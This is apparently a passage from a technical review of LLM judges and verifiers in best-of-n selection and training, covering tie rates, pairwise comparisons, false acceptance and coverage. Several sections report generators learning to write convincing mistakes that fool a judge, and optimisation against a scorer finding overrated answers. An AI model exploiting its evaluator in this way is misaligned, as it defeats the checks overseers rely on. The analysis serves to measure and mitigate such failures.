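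Zhou then had other judges score the same programs. Some judges also scored them under a more lenient instruction, and four Qwen judges of different sizes had to commit to their own solution before assessing a candidate. The table gives approval minus correctness at n = 16, in percentage points.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | | 64 |
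| Qwen3-4B | | | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | | 23 |
| Qwen3-14B | | | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 64 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 | 72 | |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9 | 16 | |

In Zhou's test on single programs, Llama accepted only 10% of correct programs under a strict instruction. After a small change in wording to a balanced instruction, it accepted 92% of incorrect programs. Llama did not separate correct programs from incorrect ones well under either instruction, so a gap near zero does not prove that a judge is useful.

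Solving the problem first helped the 8B judge but not the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Solving first worked much better in school mathematics, where the 4B judge could solve about 93% of the problems. On a test set of 128 problems, the judge still had a false acceptance rate of 72% when told to check the answer independently, but the rate fell to about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This method needs a judge that can solve the task and, in its simplest form, a final answer that a program can compare exactly. For code, the smaller gap may come partly from the judge accepting fewer programs, so it doesn't measure how much the selected programs improved.

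Selection also raised approval, but for a different reason. In self-play, the generator learned to write more convincing mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, the generator's candidates stayed the same, and the judge chose among mistakes that were already common. The 16-fold limit offered little protection because about 30% of the programs were wrong but acceptable to the judge.

### Training with a judge that stayed reliable

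Training against a judge doesn't always go this way. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems using a judge with about 26 billion parameters. For each problem, the Qwen3 model wrote eight answers. The judge estimated the probability that each was correct, without seeing the reference answer, and the update favoured answers that scored above the group's average.

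| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Judge's estimated probability | 76.8% |
| Correctness according to the answer key | 76.9% |

The team logged the correctness of all 25,600 answers written during training. The judge's average score stayed four to six points below the true accuracy, so there was no sign that the generator was learning to fool it. When only one of the eight answers was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The 59% figure is one of the few measurements of how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt while the generator is changing. It pools answers from the whole run, so it doesn't show whether the ranking got better or worse over time.

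The judge was less reliable on problems that the generator mostly failed. In a separate run on these problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The generator still improved, but appeared to gain less than it did with the answer key.

The two studies' results are compatible. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a separate judge much larger than the generator, and the generator already solved 72% of the test problems. Zhou's model judged itself and was right only a fifth of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor also built the judge they tested and trained only one generator with each reward, for 100 steps. Their result shows that a judge can remain useful during training, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

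### Large selection gains on open-ended questions

Selection with a judge can also work much better than it did on LiveCodeBench. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, with two generators and two judges, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points on a 100-point scale at n = 4 and 17.2 points at n = 40. The selected answers were better in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and n.

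The gain at n = 40 was 2.2 times the gain at n = 4, close to the 2.1 times that the normal formula predicts for a constant ρ. The average therefore shows no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues found under strong selection.

The grader that gave the scores behind these gains was another language model, GPT-OSS-120B. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family, so it may share the grader's mistakes. Both judges also had the grader's list of criteria for each question. This made judging easier than in most deployed systems, where nobody has written such a list for the user's question. If a list included an unhelpful criterion, the judge and the grader would both miss the problem.

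Zhang and colleagues also used judges to train generators, but only one pair appears in both parts of the study: GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the generator.

| Subject | Single answer without training | After training with true-or-false verdicts | After training with 0–10 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.4 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Science | 36.5 | 33.4 | 34.9 |

Scores rose slightly in medicine and fell in science after training, and rose much more with selection, but the comparison isn't reliable enough to show that training had those effects or that selection works better. The scores without training come from 200-question sets and the scores after training from 500-question sets, so differences of a few points could come from the choice of questions. The judge also scored each criterion separately during training but gave one overall score during selection. Selection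 at n = 40 also needs forty draws per prompt, compared with one for a trained generator.

The study also found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better generator. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings from 0 to 10 gave better results than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings agreed less with the verdicts of three stronger models.

### What one-step results say about training

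Landesberg ran no training and connects the audit to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The analogy is sound at the start of training. In the model that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βS), the average true quality changes with β at the rate

d(average O)/dβ = Cov(O, S)

where the covariance is over the answers to one prompt from the generator *at that value of β*. At β = 0, this is the covariance that a one-step audit measures on the original generator. If it is zero, the judge gives training no useful direction at first. A judge that only recognises easy prompts has this problem.

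The covariance can change sign as training continues. Suppose half of a generator's answers have a quality of 40 and a score of 0, and almost all the rest have a quality of 60 and a score of 1. One answer in 10,000 has a quality of 0 and a score of 2.

| Method | Share of flawed answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw, no training | 0.01% | 50.0 |
| Best of 16, no training | 0.16% | 59.9 |
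| Training, β = 3.7 | 0.8% | 59.1 |
| Training, β = 6.9 | 17% | 50.1 |
| Training, β = 9.2 | 66% | 20.1 |

Best-of-16 works almost perfectly here, and so does light training. Stronger training with the same judge makes the answers far worse than doing nothing would. A good result at n = 16 therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. An audit of 20,000 candidates, as large as Landesberg's, would contain only about two answers with this flaw.

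A bad result from a single selection is more informative than a good one. If true quality falls as n rises, the generator already writes answers that the judge overrates, and training would make them more common unless something stops it. But a failure in training is weak evidence that selection with a small n will fail, because the original generator may almost never write the harmful answers.

A team has to label new answers from the generator as it changes to find out how a judge performs during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends closely inspecting answers that have unusually high scores but little independent support, and testing the trained generator with something other than the reward model used to train it.

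## Tied scores, ratings and comparisons

A judge affects best-of-n selection only through differences in its scores. It may detect that one summary is slightly more accurate than another and still give both 85 points. In Landesberg's audit, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of candidates for the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% under the reference labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so much of the selection was random.

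Twenty values would be enough to keep ties uncommon if the judge spread its scores out. A judge that chose among 20 scores uniformly at random would tie on 5% of pairs, and with four candidates, the top score would be shared on about 10% of prompts. GPT-5 tied far more often because it gave answers to the same prompt the same few scores.

### Accuracy with and without ties

Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look much better than it is. GPT-5's 67.6% accuracy on ordinary answers covers only untied pairs, and it falls to 55.2% if every tie counts as a coin flip. The two figures are related by

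accuracy with ties = 0.5 + d × (accuracy on untied pairs − 0.5)

where d is the share of pairs without a tie. Here d is about 30%, so GPT-5's skill affected fewer than a third of the pairs. A judge that was right on only 60% of pairs but never tied would have made more correct choices.

### Asking which of two answers is better

Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could detect differences that its ratings didn't show, by putting both answers in one prompt and asking which was better. GPT-5 could call a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable. The table compares the results from ratings and direct comparisons on the same 7,000 pairs, with n = 2.

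| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties as coin flips | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The ratings tied on 3,662 of these pairs although the labels differed. Direct comparison gave a decision on 97.9% of those pairs and reached 78.5% accuracy, ranging from 66.3% for small differences in the labels to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 had therefore given equal ratings to many answers it could tell apart. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the answers side by side, though, rather than from the new output format.

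Landesberg warns that 500 of the pairs included the deliberately bad answer, which inflates recovery. But if the judge ranked these easy pairs correctly in both formats, they can't explain why comparisons did better. If they account for 10% of the possible gain, for example, recovery without them would be about 12% for ratings and 57% for comparisons, an even wider gap.

Comparisons also did well in a rough test with four candidates. Landesberg ranked the candidates by their wins on 3,741 prompts that had at least some comparison data. Recovery was 51.3%, against 20.7% for ratings on the same prompts. Almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons, so the result may depend on which pairs were in the data.

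### A full round-robin gave the opposite result

In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair of candidates, and the system returns the one with the most wins. Four candidates require six comparisons, but only four ratings if the judge scores each one separately. When Landesberg ran the full round-robin, separate ratings did better with both judges.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with ratings | Recovery with all six comparisons | Recovery with four of the six |
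|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The round-robin also used 2.4 times as many tokens as ratings with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times as many with GPT-5, because each comparison includes two answers.

These samples are small, so by the square-root rule from the main audit, each recovery figure is uncertain by about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 points with 40. The difference between the two formats may be more certain because both used the same prompts, but Landesberg gives no interval for it. Using only four comparisons gave better results than using all six, which also suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

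GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% of the possible gain here and 21.0% in the main audit, a difference too large to be noise. The candidates, labels or scoring must have differed in a way Landesberg doesn't explain. This may partly explain why the comparison results conflict. When ratings already recover 80% of the possible gain, comparisons can add little and can easily make the selection worse.

### Inconsistent comparisons

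A round-robin works best when the judge's verdicts are consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and the comparisons don't identify a winner. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found such contradictions in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found them more often among items of similar quality, which a single generator tends to produce.

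A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times with the answers in random order. GPT-4.1-mini, which did poorly in the round-robin, departed from its majority verdict 13.9% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each of the six comparisons in a round-robin, all six would match the judge's majority verdicts only 41% of the time.

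Repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote would make verdicts more stable, but it would require many more comparisons. Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Four candidates form six pairs, so that would mean 66 comparisons per prompt. Yagubyan deliberately used closely matched answers, so pairs with a clear winner would need fewer votes. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias.

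### Bias towards style

When a judge compares answers directly, an irrelevant difference can decide its preference. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote a judge's rejected answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The judge then switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% when it rated the answers separately. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that comparisons amplify a bias towards long answers and an authoritative tone.

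Ratings may be stable partly because they are coarse, so small differences between answers rarely change them, whether or not those differences are relevant. But Tripathi and colleagues also took answers that broke one or more formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Comparisons then became much worse at identifying the answer that followed every instruction, while ratings stayed about as accurate.

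A tie is sometimes correct. In another test by the same team, both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, so they were equally good by the stated criterion. Depending on the judge, ratings tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%. In best-of-n selection, an arbitrary choice between equally good answers does no harm in itself, but the judge's style preferences can do harm if they also outweigh real differences in quality.

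Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer in 72% of the tasks. A common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) gives each answer half a point if the two verdicts disagree, which turns an unreliable preference back into a tie. According to *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), position bias is a key cause of contradictory verdicts, and for stronger judges, testing both orders reduces contradictions more than choosing an order at random. Testing both orders doubles the number of calls, though, and does not remove style bias. Tripathi and colleagues measured the 35% after combining both orders.

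*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which answers designed to deceive a judge did so more easily when the judge rated each answer separately than when it compared answers.

### Why rescaling the scores doesn't change the winner

A short proof explains why calibration raised the global correlation in the audit without raising recovery. Let f be any strictly increasing function, and let candidate i have the highest score. For every other candidate j, there are two possibilities:

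- If S_i > S_j, then f(S_i) > f(S_j), so i still beats j.
- If S_i = S_j, then f(S_i) = f(S_j), so the two still tie.

Rescaling the scores with an increasing function doesn't change which candidate wins or which candidates tie for the top score. This remains true if the function differs between prompts. Isotonic regression can add ties but can't break existing ones.

Calibration can change the winner if it uses information other than the score. When Landesberg added answer length to the calibration, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average across five judges, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties but did not reliably favour the better answer.

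Rescaling scores before averaging them can also change which answer wins. Suppose one answer gets 90 and 50, and another gets 69 twice. The first has the higher average, 70 against 69. If the system takes the square root of each score before averaging, the second wins. The proof applies only to rescaling the final score.

### Averaging repeated scores

If a judge's scores vary from one run to the next, averaging several scores for each candidate leaves fewer ties. For example, a judge that normally gives 85 or 90 can average 86 or 87. If the errors are independent, averaging K scores also divides the variance of the random error by K.

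Landesberg averaged five scores per candidate on 500 prompts. Ties for the top score fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the small differences between averages were probably weak evidence of quality.

Landesberg doesn't define accuracy in this test. It can hardly be the top-1 accuracy of the main audit, which was 31.6%, because a random pick between two candidates tied for the top score finds the single best answer at most half the time, and less often when three or four are tied.

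An adaptive version scored every candidate once, then rescored only the top two until their scores were at least 0.10 apart on a 0-to-1 scale or each had three scores. In a simulation on the same data, it reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 20 for the full procedure. In a separate test on 300 prompts, accuracy fell from 39% to 35% when GPT-5 had to think step by step before giving a score.

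### Using the probabilities behind a score

A language model assigns a probability to every score it might write, but an ordinary rating keeps only one score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9, and gives another answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.3 and 8.4, so using the average breaks the tie in favor of the second answer.

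In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method on AI agents' attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Ordinary scores tied on 26.7% of pairs, and averaging 16 runs reduced this to 5.5%. Weighted scores never tied, and those from a single run were about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary scores.

Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. Only one checked its new query against the original on the real database. The judge scored the pair 100 times.

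| Method | Correct attempt scored higher | Tie | Incorrect attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin flip breaks each tie, the ordinary score is right 56% of the time, and the two weighted scores are right 69% and 77% of the time. The weighted scores make more correct choices, but they also turn some ties into confident-looking mistakes.

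*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar benefit on public test sets, where weighted ratings either matched ordinary ratings on a 10-point scale or beat them by up to 5 points of average accuracy. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer, and it can't correct a consistent bias.

### Is coarseness the main bottleneck?

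Landesberg calls the judge's coarse resolution "the primary bottleneck for directional decisions" and supports this with a simulation that keeps the judge's underlying error the same and only rounds the scores.

| Number of score levels | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

Rounding to 20 levels, the number GPT-5 used, loses only 2.7 points, so the simulation doesn't show that having 20 levels is a serious problem. Rounding to five levels loses 16.8 points, and GPT-5 may have been closer to that case, because it used only a few of its 20 values on any one prompt.

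The tie rates are better evidence for the claim. Suppose the top score is always shared and 67% of pairs tie. In the most favourable case, all four candidates tie on half the prompts, and two candidates tie above the other two on the other half. If quality is normally distributed and the judge always puts the best two on top, picking randomly between them recovers about 64% of the possible gain. A random pick recovers nothing on the prompts where all four tie, so overall recovery is about 32% if quality varies equally on all prompts. With that many ties, GPT-5 could not have come close to always choosing the best answer, however good its underlying judgement was.

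Another of Landesberg's tests gives very little evidence about the effect of coarse ratings. It forced the ratings onto a 20-level scale, but they already had only about 20 values, so there was almost nothing to round. Recovery stayed at 20.7%, which Landesberg takes as a sign that coarseness isn't the full story.

The scores may be coarse because of the rating prompt as much as the model. If the stored labels are GPT-5 scores, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests, the same model tied on only 16% of pairs in a different setup. A team with a high tie rate could try a different rating prompt before paying for comparisons.

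For other judges, accuracy matters at least as much as ties. The table adds tie rates and accuracy for the five judges whose recovery Landesberg compared with ρ:

| Judge | Tied pairs | Accuracy on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
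| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on untied pairs, but GPT-5.2 tied much less often and recovered 22 points more, which fits the claim that ties hurt selection. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B tied equally often, and Claude recovered 29 points more because it was right more often when its scores differed. Finer scores would probably help Claude more than Llama, because Llama chose the worse answer in about 40% of the pairs it scored differently.

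## Verifier pipelines that keep one of many attempts

A coding agent that makes ten attempts at a bug fix and submits one is doing best-of-n selection, and so is a mathematics system that writes a hundred solutions and returns one. In both cases, the true objective O is 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the average O of the chosen answers is the share of problems on which the system returns a correct answer.

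To succeed on a problem, the system needs at least one correct attempt, and the verifier has to pick a correct one:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the verifier picks a correct one, if one exists)

The first factor is *coverage*, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. The second factor depends on the verifier and can fall as n rises.

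Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, can far exceed success, the share for which the selected answer is correct. They had Llama 3 8B write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.4% with 10,000. The team then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by the top score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with that model's scores. Over the same range, the highest success rate among these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

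In the October 2026 preprint *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar reanalysed the published solutions and put the majority vote's accuracy near 43%. So on roughly half of the problems, the generator had written a correct solution that the vote didn't return. A majority vote returns the most common final answer, so a correct answer that is less common than a particular wrong one won't be chosen, no matter how many solutions the generator writes.

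Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found that over 90% used valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses, including on problems that the model rarely solved, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to recognise.

### Problems that leave nothing to select

If all n attempts are correct, or all are incorrect, the verifier's choice makes no difference. The table shows how much selection could help with ten attempts.

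| Chance p that an attempt is correct | Chance of both correct and incorrect attempts | Coverage | Most that selection can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 8.6 points |
| 5% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 35.1 points |
| 30% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 67.2 points |
| 90% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 10.0 points |
| 99% | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 1.0 point |

Real problem sets have many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves, so their average p is a poor guide to what selection can add. Llama 3 8B solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar calculated a coverage of only 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

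Adding a second generator has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the solve rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their attempts added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if the two models failed independently. The same pattern appears in software, where 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had not been solved by any of the 175 systems submitted.

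### Verifiers that accept or reject

Many pipelines use a verifier with only two verdicts, such as a set of tests. Let t be the chance that it accepts a correct attempt and f its false acceptance rate, the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. For each attempt,

a = t × p is the chance that it is correct and accepted

s = t × p + f × (1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted

Suppose the system returns a random accepted attempt, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all, which counts as a failure. The verifier accepts at least one attempt with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. Any accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, and since the attempts are independent, the verdicts on the others don't change this. Therefore

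P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts one, but not the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. The success rate therefore can't exceed a/s. The table shows this limit for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones.

| n | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
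| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 56.6% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 40.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 79.4% | 78.5% | 31.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79.4% | 99.4% | 32.1% |

The verifier is the same in both cases, but the ceiling is 79% on the easier problem and 32% on the harder one. An accepting verdict multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 3 to 7 on the easier problem become 27 to 7, while odds of 1 to 19 on the harder one become 9 to 19. Incorrect attempts are so common on the harder problem that the small share the verifier accepts still outnumbers the correct attempts it accepts.

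Lowering the false acceptance rate therefore helps the most on hard problems. At p = 0.05, lowering it from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 32% to 83%. If the stricter verifier also accepted only 45% of correct attempts, the ceiling would still be 70%, though the system would need more attempts to approach it. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof has a ceiling of 100%.

With few attempts, however, a strict verifier can reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar analysed published attempts by a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, along with a language model's estimate of the chance that each code change was right. A single attempt solved 32.5% of the problems. Submitting that attempt only if the estimate was at least 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected more than a fifth of the correct changes and there was no second attempt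 to replace them.

Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the false acceptance rate. With five attempts and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the reduction is at most five percentage points. This limit matters mainly for larger n.

### Stopping at the first accepted attempt

Picking at random among the accepted attempts is no better than taking the first one. Iyengar's proof relies on the fact that if attempts arrive in random order, the first accepted attempt is a random accepted attempt. A system whose verifier only accepts or rejects can therefore stop at the first accepted attempt. In a simulation on competitive programming problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation.

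Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study a system that continues until the first acceptance and show that it needs 1/s attempts on average. In the example above, that is about three attempts at p = 0.3 and seven at p = 0.05. Their result for the remaining shortfall depends on t − f, known as Youden's index. In the notation used here, the ceiling exceeds the success rate of a single random attempt by

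a/s − p = p × (1 − p) × (t − f) / s

The numerator is the covariance between verdict and correctness for attempts at one problem. The covariance, and therefore the gain, is zero if the verifier accepts correct and incorrect attempts equally often, or if p is 0 or 1.

### Can a weak generator catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The original tests miss many bugs, and later versions of both sets add many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the reference label.

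Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. With these tests as the verifier, several models would not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many attempts they were given.

Iyengar's reanalysis measured the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept. The original HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna 7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false acceptance rate rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy. This result is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, though the two seem opposed at first, because they measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong.

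A made-up pair of models shows how both can be true. Any solution that passes the extended tests also passes the original ones, so t = 1.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, p | 8% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions that pass the tests, f | 1.5% | 31% |
| Accepted solutions that are wrong | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| Ceiling, a/s | 85.3% | 96.7% |

The strong model's few mistakes are probably subtle ones that simple tests miss, while most of the weak model's mistakes fail the tests immediately. But the weak model makes so many mistakes that the ones the tests miss are a larger share of the answers they accept. The weak model's ceiling of 85.3% is below the 90% that the strong model reaches with a single attempt.

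A verifier's false acceptance rate thus depends on both the verifier and the generator, so a team that upgrades its generator has to measure the rate again. The effect may be less serious for scoring verifiers. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. With a fixed score threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. The larger model's answers, both right and wrong, mostly had higher scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n among answers from one generator.

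### When the verifier is also the reference label

If a study uses the same tests to choose an attempt and to decide whether it is correct, the false acceptance rate is zero by definition, and success equals coverage. Brown and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A deployed agent doesn't have those tests for a new bug, so 56% is what a perfect verifier would achieve by the benchmark's standard.

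The tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same code. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an estimated error rate of 5% to 10% for that newer benchmark.

Passing every test also doesn't make code usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large software projects. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was of low general quality. If O is the maintainer's decision in METR's later review and the tests are the verifier, a/s is about one half. If a pipeline chose at random among passing changes, maintainers would probably accept about half of its submissions, even after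 a thousand attempts. The maintainers' review covered only 95 of the 500 problems, and the share surely varies between agents.

### When a wrong answer is worse than no answer

So far, a wrong answer and no answer have counted equally as failures. In software, a bug that passes the tests can do more damage than a missing feature. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct solution a value of 1, no solution a value of 0, and an accepted but wrong solution a negative value, which they varied. With a wrong solution valued at −4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though they counted computation as free.

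This happens because the problems differ in difficulty. The system solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard problems, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. Suppose p is 0.8 for half of the problems and 0.05 for the other half, with the same verifier as before. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −2.

| n | Share of returned answers that are wrong | Average value per problem |
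|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 31% | 0.06 |
| 30 | 35% | −0.05 |

Two attempts are best here, and with thirty the system does more harm than good, even though it solves more problems as attempts are added. For a single problem, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if a/s exceeds C/(1 + C), where C is the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. If C is 4, the threshold is 80%. At p = 0.3, the verifier in the first example has a ceiling of 79%, just below that threshold, so the best number of attempts would be zero.

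### Verifiers that give a score

A scoring verifier can rank the attempts instead of only dividing them into two groups, and the system returns the one at the top. Let F(S) again be the share of the generator's answers to this problem that score below S. For scores without ties, Iyengar's formula is

P(success) = n × p × E[F(S)^(n−1) | the attempt is correct]

Subtracting p gives the covariance identity for the gain, with an O of 0 or 1.

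As n grows, the probability of selecting a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, provided that this share settles to a fixed value as scores rise. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the limit is instead the share of correct answers among all those it accepts.

Verifiers often give only a few distinct scores. In that case, let R_b be the share of attempts with score b or lower, R_(b−1) the share with a lower score than b, and c_b the share of correct attempts among those with score b. With ties broken at random,

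P(success) = Σ (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × c_b, summed over all scores b

The bracket is the chance that b is the highest score among the n attempts. In the following example, p is 0.3 and both scoring verifiers use three scores. The lowest score goes to exactly the kinds of attempts that the accept-or-reject verifier rejected. The top score goes to 2% of all attempts, and the middle score goes to the rest of the attempts that verifier accepted. Half of the top-scored attempts are correct with verifier A, and all of them are correct with verifier B.

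| n | Accept or reject | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| 30 | 79% | 67% | 88% |
| 100 | 79% | 54% | 97% |
| No limit | 79% | 50% | 100% |

Verifier A does best at ten attempts and then gets worse, because with more attempts the system is more likely to find one that A overrates. These overrated attempts, one in fifty, account for the entire difference between A and Verifier B, which keeps improving and passes the 79% ceiling.

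The 2021 school mathematics verifiers behaved like verifier A. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier was trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so it may have seen few of the unusual solutions that score highest among thousands. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse signs of correctness. Such signs can be useful for judging most solutions but misleading for the highest-scored ones.

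Whether a top score works better than a simple verdict depends on the task, as Iyengar's comparison shows. The comparison used answers from Llama 3.1 70B and scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers.

| | Highest Weaver score | Random answer among those a language-model judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86% to 93% | about 81% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | about 43% | 46% to 49% |

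For the coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, submitting the highest-scored of 16 attempts beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points. Part of that advantage comes from always submitting an attempt. The threshold rule submits nothing when it rejects every attempt, which counts as a failure.

The success rate is also hard to predict because it depends on the top scores. Iyengar used six attempts per problem to forecast the success rate with 16 attempts, and the forecast was 2.4 points too high. Replacing the measured extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal curve made the forecast 7.4 points too low.

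### What an AUC hides

Developers often summarise a scoring verifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A verifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores correct answers above incorrect ones has an AUC of 1.

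For attempts at one problem, the AUC gives the exact gain at n = 2. If both attempts are correct, the system succeeds. If exactly one is correct, which has probability 2p(1 − p), it succeeds with a probability equal to the AUC. Subtracting p leaves

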